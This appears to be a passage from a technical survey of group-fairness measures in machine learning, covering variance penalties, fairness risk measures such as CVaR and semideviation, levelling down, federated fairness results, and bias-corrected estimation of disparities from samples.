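| EMNIST, EAGLE, λ = 1 | 68.7% | 0.073 | −0.381 | 0.020 |
| EMNIST, EAGLE, λ = 5 | 65.0% | 0.203 | −0.245 | 0.020 |
| DirtyMNIST, FedAvg | 88.9% | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 |
| DirtyMNIST, EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | 89.7% | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 |
| DirtyMNIST, EAGLE, λ = 1 | 84.3% | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 |
| DirtyMNIST, EAGLE, λ = 3 | 81.8% | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 |

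On DirtyMNIST, the worst-off client did best at λ = 0.3, where the variance was slightly higher than under FedAvg. At λ = 3, the variance fell by 94 percent, but every client would have done better with its own model. An institution that chose λ by variance alone would therefore pick a model that gives no client a reason to take part. On EMNIST, the moderate penalty helped the worst-off client, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement may be due to chance.

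The method also requires a good estimate of each client's best achievable loss. Clients with few records cannot provide one, and they often have the most to gain from a shared model.

### Recent federated comparisons

Other papers from 2026 supplement the variance with other measures. *FedPCD* (2026), which introduces a method for combining clients' updates, warns that a small spread means little unless accuracy is competitive. In its experiments, methods whose accuracy stayed near 10 percent, the level of random guessing with ten classes, had a small spread because they served all clients badly. The two rival methods closest to FedPCD in accuracy had the largest spread. *CRAFT* (2026) judges fairness by the average accuracy and the accuracy of the best and worst 10 percent of clients, which shows whether the spread shrank because the worst-served clients did better or because the best-served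 did worse.

Two papers on federated learning also use the law of total variance. *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) uses the classes a model predicts as its groups, and reports the variance of the class averages separately from the average variance within classes. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) applies the law to client devices that are often offline. It divides the number of training rounds each client joins by how often that client is available. The expected value of this ratio differs between clients under ordinary selection, and the proposed scheme reduces the variance of these expected values to zero.

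Differences in fairness between federated methods are often too small to establish with a few training runs. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) tested UPGrad, another rule for combining updates, with 10 or 15 random seeds per setting. All 12 fairness comparisons favoured UPGrad, and the accuracy of the worst client rose by 1.6 points in one setting. But only two of the 12 differences were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests, and none were afterwards. Four differences in accuracy remained significant after the correction.

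## From variance to other measures of deviation: fairness risk measures

The variance of group losses falls whether a model improves for the group it serves worst or gets worse for the group it serves best. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) treat the variance as one of many measures of how far group losses deviate from each other. They set out the properties that a good measure should have, and neither the variance nor the standard deviation has all of them.

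### The group loss as a random variable

Let L be the group loss of a randomly chosen person. It takes the value L(s) with probability p(s), and its mean μ is the ordinary average loss.

Williamson and Menon call a predictor perfectly fair if L is constant, the condition that Bénesse and colleagues call equality of errors. A predictor is approximately fair if D(L) < ε, where D is a measure of deviation, a number that is zero when L is constant and positive otherwise. For training, they turn the limit into a penalty and minimize

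E[L] + λ·D(L)

where λ sets the weight on fairness. Coarse loss variance is one possible D, and the standard deviation with λ = 1 gives Holland and Tanabe's objective.

For two groups, the paper gives the standard deviation as half the gap between their losses, which is true only if the groups are the same size. In general, the gap is multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), as for predictions, where p is one group's share of the population. When one group makes up 5 percent of the population, this factor is 0.22 instead of 0.5, so a λ chosen for equal groups penalizes the gap less than half as strongly as it would if the groups were equal.

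### Levelling down

Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so with λ = 2 the objective is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the first group's loss rises to 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the objective falls to 1. Minimizing it therefore makes the model as bad for the first group as it is for the second. In a diagnostic model, this would mean more missed illnesses in one group and no fewer in the other. Equality of this kind is usually called levelling down.

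Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, gives a similar example for uncertain costs. He traces the problem to the standard deviation, which treats variation below the mean the same as variation above it.

The effect of each group's loss on the objective shows when levelling down can occur. If the loss of group s rises slightly, the objective changes at the rate

p(s)·(1 + λ·(L(s) − μ)/σ)

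where σ is the standard deviation of L. This rate is negative for any group whose loss is more than 1/λ standard deviations below the average, so training then gains from serving that group worse. By the earlier bound, a group with share p can lie at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the average. Levelling down is therefore impossible if

λ ≤ √(p/(1 − p))

for the smallest group. With groups of 60, 30 and 10 percent, λ can be at most 1/3, and with a 1 percent group it can be at most 0.1. A penalty this small may do little to narrow the gaps.

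Using the variance instead of the standard deviation weakens the effect but does not remove it. With λ = 2, group losses of 0 and 1 give an objective of 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, while losses of 0.5 and 1 give 0.75 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.875. Raising the first group's loss from 0 to 0.5 therefore lowers the objective.

A hard cap on the variance can also force levelling down, as in the earlier example of a hospital with old scanners.

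### How training can become nonconvex

A loss is convex in a model's coefficients if its value midway between any two settings of them is never more than the average of its values at those settings. Convexity makes training much easier, because every local minimum is also a global one.

Suppose a model has one coefficient θ. Group A's loss is θ², and group B's loss is 1 whatever the coefficient. Both losses are convex. But if the groups are the same size and λ = 2, the mean plus twice the standard deviation is

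1.5 − 0.5·θ² for θ between −1 and 1

This curve peaks at θ = 0, the best setting for group A. Its lowest points are at θ = −1 and θ = 1, where both groups have a loss of 1. An optimizer that starts near zero moves away from the best model, and its starting point determines which of the two bad models it reaches.

As Royset explains, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not monotonic, so the score can rise when some group losses fall and none rise. Williamson and Menon attribute the problem to the standard deviation's lack of convexity, but the score is a convex function of the group losses.

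Convex training relies on both monotonicity and convexity. At the midpoint between two settings of the coefficients, each group's loss is at most the average of its losses at the two settings. Monotonicity means that the score of the midpoint losses is no higher than the score of those averages, and convexity means that the score of the averages is no higher than the average of the scores at the two settings.

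If the losses are linear in the coefficients, the losses at the midpoint between two sets of coefficients equal the averages of the losses at those two sets, and training stays convex even without monotonicity. Earlier methods, such as that of Zafar and colleagues, therefore used a linear loss in the fairness term and a different loss for accuracy. Williamson and Menon use the same loss for both and change the measure of deviation instead.

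### Seven axioms

Let R(L) be a rule that combines the group losses into one score. Williamson and Menon call R a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | The score of a blend of two sets of losses is at most the same blend of their scores | Together with monotonicity, it keeps training convex |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying all losses by a positive number multiplies the score by it | The units of the loss should not affect which model is best |
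| Monotonicity | If no group's loss rises, the score does not rise | The score should not reward harm to a group |
| Lower semicontinuity | The sets of losses with a score of at most c are closed | It avoids technical problems with limits |
| Translation invariance | Adding c to every loss adds c to the score | An equal change for everyone does not affect unfairness |
| Aversity | The score exceeds the average loss unless all groups have the same loss | Inequality should always count against a model |
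| Law invariance | Only the distribution of L matters | The names of the groups should be irrelevant |

The mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation satisfies every axiom except monotonicity. Replacing the standard deviation with the variance also violates positive homogeneity, because measuring losses in cents instead of dollars multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000. The mean loss alone fails only aversity, and the largest group loss satisfies all seven axioms.

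Williamson and Menon consider only positive homogeneity dispensable, but they do not claim that measures outside their list are illegitimate.

Law invariance is the most ethically debatable axiom. It implies that swapping the losses of two equally large groups leaves the score unchanged, even if one group has long suffered discrimination. Users who want to give one group more protection can replace the population shares with other weights. The paper suggests, for example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for two groups.

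### The link to finance

The first five axioms define a coherent risk measure in financial mathematics, so every fairness risk measure is a coherent risk measure. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much money to reserve for future losses. A portfolio's loss depends on which future scenario occurs, just as a predictor's average loss depends on the group. The mathematics is the same, with groups in place of scenarios and population shares in place of probabilities.

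This connection makes a large body of existing results available. One theorem, by Rockafellar and Uryasev, pairs each suitable risk measure with a measure of deviation:

R(L) = E[L] + D(L)

It also shows that R is monotone exactly when

D(L) ≤ max L − E[L]

for all possible losses. The penalty must never exceed the distance from the average loss to the worst group's loss. In the levelling-down example, that distance is 0.5, while the penalty, with λ included, is 1.

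Some familiar risk measures fail the axioms too. Value at risk, which is widely used in finance, is a quantile, such as the loss that a portfolio exceeds in only 10 percent of scenarios. Royset shows that it is not convex. It also does not depend on how large the losses beyond the quantile are, so a model could treat a small group arbitrarily badly without raising the value at risk.

### Conditional value at risk

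Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take the size of those losses into account. At level α, it is the average loss of the worst-off share 1 − α of the population, counted by groups. Financial writers also call it expected shortfall, and Royset calls it the superquantile. It can be written as a minimum over one extra number, ρ:

CVaR(L) = min over ρ of { ρ + E[max(L − ρ, 0)] / (1 − α) }

Royset explains the formula with the example of a firm that faces an uncertain cost. The firm sets aside an amount ρ now, and every dollar of cost beyond it counts 1/(1 − α) times. Setting aside too much wastes money, but setting aside too little leaves too much of the cost to be counted at this higher rate. The best ρ is the loss at which the worst-off share begins.

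Suppose the lender's three groups, with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, have error rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent. At α = 0.8, the worst-off fifth of the population consists of the whole smallest group and a third of the middle group. Its average loss is

(0.1 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20) / 0.2 = 0.30

The formula gives the same result with ρ = 0.20, since 0.20 + (0.1 × 0.20)/0.2 = 0.30. The level moves the objective from the average loss to the worst group's loss:

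| Level α | Weight of the largest group | Middle group | Smallest group | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 40% | 13% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.9 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |

Williamson and Menon relate the two ends of this range to political philosophy. For α near 1, the objective follows John Rawls's maximin principle, that an arrangement should be judged by how the worst-off fare. For α near 0 and equally weighted groups, it corresponds to the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges an arrangement by how people fare on average.

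CVaR can also distinguish between models whose group error rates have the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose there are five groups of equal size. One model has an error rate of 30 percent on four groups and 80 percent on the fifth, and another has 50 percent on four groups and zero on the fifth. Both have a mean of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points, but at α = 0.8 the CVaR is 80 percent for the first and 50 percent for the second.

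A user can combine several levels, since weighted averages of CVaR at different levels also satisfy the axioms. Royset notes that a large class of reasonable risk measures takes this form.

### The objective for real data

CVaR can multiply a group's weight by at most 1/(1 − α). If groups count by population share, a 1 percent group has only a 10 percent weight at α = 0.9, and it needs α = 0.99 to have full weight. The version of the objective that Williamson and Menon use on data instead gives each of the n groups the same weight:

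min over f and ρ of { ρ + Σ max(L̂(s) − ρ, 0) / (n(1 − α)) }

where f is the predictor and L̂(s) is the average loss of group s in the sample. For a fixed ρ, groups whose loss is below ρ have no influence on training. The objective is convex whenever the group losses are convex in the model's coefficients.

With equal weights, the lender's three groups have a CVaR of 23.3 percent at α = 0, 30 percent at α = 1/3 and 40 percent when α is 2/3 or more. The paper describes this equal-weight CVaR as the average of the nα largest group losses, but its formula implies the average of the n(1 − α) largest. With ten groups and α = 0.9, the objective is therefore the largest group loss.

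The paper also presents the method as suitable for continuous attributes. But if everyone has a different value of S, each person is a group of one, and the objective becomes the average of the highest individual losses. S then has no influence on training. Researchers had already proposed this objective to make classifiers more robust. Using CVaR with exact ages or incomes would require estimating the average loss at each value of S, for example by kernel smoothing.

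### Williamson and Menon's experiments

Williamson and Menon tested the objective on a synthetic dataset with two features and on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained linear models with nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, on 100 random splits into 80 percent training and 20 percent test data. They measured performance by the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on actual positives and actual negatives. They measured unfairness by the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the shares of actual positives that the model identifies.

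As α increased, the error rose and the gap narrowed. They also compared CVaR with an ordinary support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) and with a fairness method by Donini and colleagues. CVaR was generally competitive with the fairness method, though this comparison used only one split.

The experiments provide little information about intermediate levels of α. With two equally weighted groups, the worst-off half of the population is one entire group, so CVaR equals the larger group loss whenever α is at least 0.5. Five of the nine levels therefore define the same training objective, and any differences between their results must come from the optimizer or the tuning of other settings.

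Another test on Adult used a continuous attribute, the census weight that estimates how representative each person is, so nearly everyone was a separate group. The model's scores, with the sign adjusted for the true outcome, were more alike at α = 0.9 than at α = 0.1. This confirms that the objective can even out results between individuals, but it is not evidence about disparities related to a sensitive attribute.

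### The gaps that CVaR permits

CVaR does not penalize the gap that remains once the worst-off group's error rate is as low as the model can make it. Suppose the smallest group's error rate cannot fall below 40 percent. At α = 0.9, the CVaR is 40 percent whether the other two groups have error rates of 5 percent or 40 percent. A 40 percent cap on CVaR would therefore allow a gap of 35 points or more. By contrast, a cap of 2 points on the standard deviation would limit the gap between the groups with 10 and 60 percent shares to 6.8 points.

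Williamson and Menon acknowledge that a large λ on the standard deviation strongly controls the variance of the group losses, whereas a large α puts weight only on the most extreme losses.

No objective can both guarantee a small gap between groups and never improve when a better-off group is harmed. If one group's error rate is stuck at 40 percent, keeping every gap below 10 points means raising any lower error rates to above 30 percent. A monotone score never improves when a group's error rate rises, so raising those rates cannot improve it.

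Which property matters more depends on the application. A diagnostic model that misses fewer illnesses in one group does not harm other groups by doing so, so there is little reason to make it worse for that group just to close the gap. But because job applicants compete with one another, a screening model that identifies talent more reliably in one group harms equally talented people in other groups. A limit on the variance is easier to defend in such competitive settings, or where a legal rule is based on a direct comparison of error rates.

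Minimizing CVaR at a high α can also raise the error rate for most people by a lot to lower it slightly for the worst-off group. Suppose a second model has error rates of 35, 35 and 39 percent instead of 10, 20 and 40. At α = 0.9 it has the lower CVaR, 39 against 40 percent, although its average error rate is 35 percent instead of 16. A more moderate level of α = 0.8 avoids this by favoring the original model, which has a CVaR of 30 percent against 37.

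### Penalties for losses above the average

Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, use another coherent measure, the mean plus upper semideviation. It penalizes only losses above the average:

E[L] + κ·(E[max(L − μ, 0)^q])^(1/q)

where κ lies between 0 and 1, and the order q is at least 1. A higher order puts more emphasis on groups far above the average. For the lender's error rates, the average is 0.16 and the semideviation of order 1 is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.036, so with κ = 1 the objective is 0.196.

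At order 1, the semideviation is exactly half the average absolute deviation, E|L − μ|, because deviations above and below the average always balance. The limit κ ≤ 1 prevents levelling down; counting only deviations above the average would not be enough. With κ = 4, the objective would again be 1.5 for losses of 0 and 1, and raising the first group's loss to 1 would again lower it.

The following table compares four objectives for two groups of equal size. The second group's loss stays at 1, while the first group's loss rises from 0 to 1:

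| Group losses | Mean + 2 × standard deviation | Mean + 2 × variance | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Mean + semideviation, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the semideviation objective is lowest when the first group's loss is 0. CVaR does not reward levelling down, but at this level it does not penalize it either. Dentcheva and Tian also propose a blend of the mean and CVaR, which would penalize levelling down because every group's loss affects the mean.

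The limit on κ also restricts how much the semideviation can help a small group. At order 1, the semideviation can at most double a group's weight in training. A group with a 1 percent share therefore gets at most 2 percent of the weight, however badly the model performs on it.

### A classifier with three levels of averaging

Dentcheva and Tian build a classifier that handles any number of classes, the outcomes that the model has to tell apart. It combines losses in three steps:

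1. For each true class and each group, combine the errors of individuals into one risk.
2. Within each class, combine the risks of the groups.
3. Combine the risks of the classes.

The second step compares only people with the same true outcome, as Khani and colleagues did in their tests. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p of a class and risks r₁ and r₂, it gives

p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂ + κ·p(1 − p)·|r₁ − r₂|

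In the 2025 paper, the third step can be a simple average. The follow-up, *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026), also penalizes differences between classes. It extends the two-group formula to a sum over all pairs of groups, but the sum no longer equals the semideviation when there are three or more groups. For the lender's error rates, the sum is 0.042 and the semideviation is 0.036.

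The 2025 fairness test used a survey of 1,885 people to predict whether they had taken a drug in the past year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. To simulate unreliable records, Dentcheva and Tian switched the recorded gender of 20 percent of the people in the data for training and validation. They measured fairness by the ratio of the lower true positive rate to the higher one, so 1 is perfect. The averages over 20 runs were:

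| Method | F1 score | Ratio of true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.815 | 0.788 |
| Robust classifier with fairness constraints | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Semideviation classifier | 0.810 | 0.896 |

The improvement over the ordinary SVM is clear. The lead of 0.027 over the other fairness method is less convincing, because the ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.06 across runs.

### Larger tests in 2026

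The 2026 paper uses much more data. On Adult, Dentcheva and Tian drew 20,000 records for each of 100 runs and used sex or race as the sensitive attribute. On census data about public health insurance, they trained only on Californians and tested in eight states, including California. For this dataset, they also combined sex and race into ten groups.

Besides the F1 score and the ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate, they report how often a statistical test at the 5 percent level rejected equal true positive rates. Each cell shows the ordinary SVM first and the semideviation classifier second:

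| Dataset and attribute | Groups | Ratio of true positive rates | F1 score | Tests that rejected equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 2 | 0.833 → 0.953 | 0.781 → 0.787 | 76% → 8% |
| Adult, race | 3 | 0.743 → 0.876 | 0.781 → 0.789 | 54% → 10% |
| Insurance, sex | 2 | 0.951 → 0.967 | 0.670 → 0.668 | 6.5% → 4.9% |
| Insurance, race | 5 | 0.747 → 0.819 | 0.670 → 0.669 | 11.0% → 7.4% |
| Insurance, sex and race | 10 | 0.565 → 0.665 | 0.670 → 0.669 | 8.0% → 6.4% |

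The Adult results are strong evidence for the method, which removed most of the measured disparity and slightly improved the F1 score. When Dentcheva and Tian raised κ for the groups from 0 to 1 and kept the other settings fixed, the ratio rose from 0.851 to 0.950 for sex and from 0.764 to 0.839 for race. The penalty on differences between groups therefore produced much of the improvement.

The advantage over other fairness methods was smaller. For sex, the method of Zafar and colleagues reached a ratio of 0.948, statistically indistinguishable from 0.953. For race, the semideviation classifier was ahead by 0.0175, a statistically significant difference.

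The semideviation classifier was also robust to errors in the sensitive attribute. When 20 percent of the training records listed the wrong sex, its ratio fell only from 0.953 to 0.946. The ratio fell from 0.927 to 0.905 for the method of Donini and colleagues, and from 0.939 to 0.903 for a classifier with an explicit constraint on true positive rates. The method of Zafar and colleagues was just as stable as the semideviation classifier.

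The insurance results are harder to interpret. Even if the true positive rates were equal in the population, about 5 percent of the tests would reject equality by chance. The ordinary SVM had rejection rates of 6.5 to 11 percent, so there was little detectable disparity to remove. A ratio as low as 0.565 for ten groups may mostly reflect random variation in the smallest groups.

κ for the groups had almost no effect on the insurance data. The gains came from the penalty on differences between the two outcome classes, which compares people with and without public insurance and does not directly compare demographic groups. This penalty may have produced the gains by raising the true positive rates of all groups, since the same 5-point gap gives a ratio of 0.90 between rates of 45 and 50 percent but 0.94 between rates of 75 and 80 percent.

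The average F1 score also hides large differences between states. In the test by sex, F1 rose from 0.627 to 0.651 in California but fell from 0.674 to 0.638 in Texas. It also fell by 2 to 3 points in Florida and Georgia.

Dentcheva and Tian also checked whether their method made treatment within groups less equal, a risk that Speicher and colleagues had identified. Compared with the ordinary SVM, Dentcheva and Tian's method reduced the within-group part of Speicher and colleagues' inequality index by 3 to 6 percent on Adult and by 10 to 11 percent on the insurance data. The other fairness methods increased it slightly. But this index also tends to fall when a classifier makes more positive predictions, which could explain some of the difference.

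Despite the papers' titles, every fairness test involved only two classes, and the evidence for more classes concerns accuracy. In the 2025 paper, Dentcheva and Tian trained classifiers to distinguish three handwritten digits after mislabelling 10 percent of the training images. Penalizing differences between the digits' risks gave an average F1 score of 0.730, compared with 0.698 for the best of four classifiers that used a weighted average, and the score was higher in all 30 runs.

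## Estimating the variance of group averages from data

The formulas so far treat each group's average as known, but an auditor has only a sample. The simplest estimate of V, called the plug-in estimate, replaces the true averages in the formula with sample averages. This estimate is too large on average, because sampling error adds to the variance between the groups' sample averages.

### Noise that looks like disparity

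Suppose a lender has 20 groups of applicants, each with a true approval rate of 50 percent, and an auditor samples 50 people from each. Each group's sample rate has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), about 7 percentage points. The 20 sample rates will therefore have a standard deviation of about 7 points, even though V is zero. The highest and lowest rates will typically be about 63 and 37 percent, a ratio of about 0.58, so even a fair lender would typically fail the four-fifths rule.

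If the sample has n people and contains the groups in their true proportions, the expected plug-in estimate is

V + (1/n)·Σ (1 − p(s))·σ²(s)

where σ²(s) is the variance of predictions within group s. The average of a group with n·p(s) members has a sampling variance of σ²(s)/(n·p(s)), and the weight p(s) in V cancels the p(s) in the denominator. Each group therefore adds about σ²(s)/n, whatever its size. The factor 1 − p(s) appears because the overall sample average shares some of the noise.

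If all K groups have the same within-group variance σ², the noise term is (K − 1)·σ²/n. For the 20 groups, it is 19 × 0.25/1,000 = 0.00475. Reducing it to 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one percentage point, would require a sample of 47,500 people. The noise term is much smaller with few groups. For the lender with three groups, the expected plug-in estimate from a sample of 1,000 applicants is 0.0040, compared with a true V of 0.0035.

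Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that other common measures have the same flaw. They examined the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest group results, the largest and the average distance from the mean, the variance, and the generalized entropy index. In simulations with about 5,000 people in 5 to 150 groups, every measure was too high on average.

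The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. If a classifier is 90 percent accurate for everyone, the measured group accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.3 points when 5,000 people are divided into 10 equal groups, and 4.2 points when they are divided into 100. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier treats people less equally by language than by age, only because there are more languages than age groups.

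*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) describes a similar problem with calibration error, the absolute difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Taking the absolute value makes chance errors in either direction positive, which biases the estimate upward. This bias tends to be larger in smaller groups, so a model can look worse calibrated for a minority only because the minority has fewer records.

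### The double-corrected estimator

Lum and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting an estimate of the noise. They give every group equal weight, so the expected sample variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. The corrected estimate is

sample variance − (1/K)·Σ r(s)(1 − r(s))/n(s)

where r(s) is the sample rate of group s and n(s) is its size. Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different purpose. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero.

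An auditor also needs an interval that shows how uncertain the estimate is, and the bootstrap is a common way to get one. It repeatedly draws a new sample, with replacement, from the people in the original sample and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

Here the bootstrap fails even with the corrected estimate. The original rates already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds nearly the same amount again. If μ is a group's true rate and n its size, the variance of a resampled rate is

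μ(1 − μ)·(2/n − 1/n²)

For the 20 groups of 50 people, the noise variance in each resample is 0.0099 instead of 0.005. The ordinary correction removes only about half of this noise, so the estimated standard deviations still cluster around 7 points. The double-corrected estimator subtracts both sources of noise from each resample.

Lum and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with about 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95 percent interval contained the true variance:

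| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people each, all rates 80% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 10 to 90 people, all rates 80% | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 50 people each, rates from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10 to 90 people, rates from 10% to 90% | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a classifier on Adult and compared its results across five racial groups, eight age groups and their 40 combinations. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

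This does not show that the true positive rates are equal. The oldest age group makes up only 0.1 percent of the test set, or about 15 people, and only those with high incomes count towards its true positive rate. The data could hardly have ruled out even a large disparity for this group.

Equal weights make such small groups especially influential. A group of 15 people with a true rate of 50 percent adds 0.0021 to the variance across eight equally weighted groups, but only 0.00002 to V, which weights groups by size.

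The correction also fails for groups with only one member, which are common among combinations of race and age in the Adult dataset. The observed rate r in such a group is either 0 or 1, so r(1 − r) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing, even though a single decision provides very little evidence about the group's true rate.

### How quickly the estimates improve

The bias makes the between-group variance of losses harder to estimate than the variance of individual losses. Khani and colleagues proved that with n records and T combinations of sensitive attributes, the error of the plug-in estimate is at most of order √(T/n). For the variance of individual losses, the bound is of order √(1/n). Two attributes with 20 values each form 400 combinations, so the bound is about 20 times as large, and the same guarantee requires about 400 times as many records.

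These are worst-case limits, and the actual difference can be much smaller. If losses lie between 0 and 1, their variance within a group is at most 0.25. With 400 groups and 40,000 records, the plug-in bias is at most 0.0025, while √(T/n) is 0.1. The bias also falls faster as n grows, in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

### Sharing information between groups

Leaving out small groups reduces the noise but may exclude the groups that most need protection. An auditor can instead use data from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression across all groups instead of calculating each average separately. This made the estimates considerably more accurate, especially for small groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*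 (2018) had already proposed hierarchical models for the same purpose.

Many such methods pull noisy averages towards the overall average. This improves the estimate for each group but makes the variance of the adjusted averages too small. Suppose the true variance and the noise variance are both 0.005. The best adjustment halves each group's distance from the mean, which reduces the observed variance from 0.010 to 0.0025, half the true value.

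A multilevel model avoids this problem by estimating the true variance as a separate parameter. *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (2022) uses such a model to summarize inequality between intersecting social groups of students in London. The model treats the groups' true averages as draws from a common distribution, whose variance measures the inequality.

### Tests for individual groups

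A single variance does not identify which groups fare badly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tests each group's approval rate against the rate for everyone else. It uses a normal approximation if the group and the rest of the population each include at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian simulation, which gives usable intervals for small groups.

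They also calculated the smallest disparity that a test at the 5 percent level can detect. If 30 percent of all applicants are refused, a group of ten needs at least six refusals for the difference to be significant. If 50 percent are refused, it needs nine. If 90 percent are refused, no result can be significant for a group of fewer than 35 people, because even 34 refusals out of 34 could plausibly happen by chance.

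Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, so a significance test cannot replace a tolerance. With a million people in each of two groups, a gap of 0.14 percentage points between approval rates near 50 percent is statistically significant, although few people would consider it important.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) combines the size of a group's gap with its uncertainty in a "significant excess", the distance from zero to the gap's confidence interval. A gap of 12 points with an interval from 4 to 20 counts as 4 points, and the same gap with an interval from −2 to 26 counts as zero. A real gap in a small group often counts as zero, so this measure errs in the opposite direction from the plug-in estimate.

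A fairness penalty on observed gaps may also make a model sacrifice accuracy to remove differences that are only noise in the training sample, which the paper calls fairness overfitting. Its training method, SAFER, mainly penalizes the part of each gap above a noise threshold. SAFER treats the threshold as a constant when it calculates each update, because the optimizer could otherwise lower the penalty by raising the threshold instead of narrowing the gap. When groups were small, SAFER achieved a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the methods it was compared with.

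### Testing thousands or millions of groups

Combinations of 20 yes/no attributes define more than a million groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) study how much data an auditor needs to distinguish a model with no disparity from one with a disparity of at least ε.

If the disparity is the largest gap between any group's average and the overall average, the sample size has to grow in proportion to the number of groups. Only one group may have a gap, and detecting a gap of ε takes roughly 1/ε² people from that group. If K groups are equally large, a random sample of n people contains only about n/K members of each, so n has to be of order K/ε². For a million groups and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million people. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that no test on a random sample can avoid this growth.

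Their alternative applies CVaR to the gaps. With 1,000 equally weighted groups and α = 0.9, CVaR is the average gap of the 100 groups furthest from the overall average. The test statistic estimates the between-group variance, which is never smaller than (1 − α)·CVaR². The test reports a disparity if the estimate is at least (1 − α)ε²/2.

The estimate avoids most of the plug-in bias by using pairs of people. If two different people come from the same group, the expected product of their outcomes is the square of the group's true average. A squared sample average also includes each person's outcome multiplied by itself. The estimate leaves out these extra products because they cause the bias.

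Counting pairs also shows why less data is needed. A random sample of n people from K equal groups contains about n²/(2K) pairs from the same group. With a million groups, 1,000 people yield half a pair on average, and 10,000 people yield 50. The required sample therefore grows with the square root of K, and when groups are equally large, no test of this CVaR on a random sample can improve on that rate.

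An auditor who can choose whom to sample can instead pick groups at random and take two people from each. Every sampled person then belongs to a pair, and the required sample size no longer depends on the number of groups, provided that no group has a large weight. The required sample size is of order 1/(ε⁴(1 − α)²). Ignoring constant factors, this is a million for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, which is less than K/ε² only if there are more than 10,000 groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also studies auditors who choose their queries, but its target is the largest disparity between two groups.

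The CVaR test protects individual groups less well. If one group out of 1,000 has a gap of 50 points and the others have almost none, the CVaR at α = 0.9 is only about half a point. The test would probably miss this disparity, and a random sample might not include anyone from the group. The theory also covers only yes/no outcomes.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the difference with 50,000 people, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9. They calculate that testing becomes impossible above about 200,000 groups for the largest gap and about 39 million for CVaR, although their formula for CVaR gives about a billion. These are upper limits, so they do not show that the CVaR test works with that many groups. They also allow an error rate of 45 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

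Simulations with 1,024 groups provide more direct evidence. A fifth of the groups had an approval rate of 5 percent and the rest had 50 percent. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the CVaR test scored below 0.2 with 300 people, while the test of the largest gap never scored below 0.3 with up to 1,500 people. However, the design favours CVaR because so many groups had a large gap.

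### Upper limits that hold for any distribution

A regulator may want a guarantee that disparity is below some level, but a corrected estimate alone does not provide one. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) gives upper limits for many measures of dispersion, including the variance of group losses, CVaR and differences between group medians.

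The method first constructs a band that contains a group's whole loss distribution with high probability. The band gives a lower and an upper limit for the group's average loss, and the limits for all groups determine the largest possible dispersion among the averages. If the average loss is between 0.10 and 0.20 in one group and between 0.15 and 0.30 in another, the gap is at most 0.20, so for groups of equal size the variance is at most 0.01.

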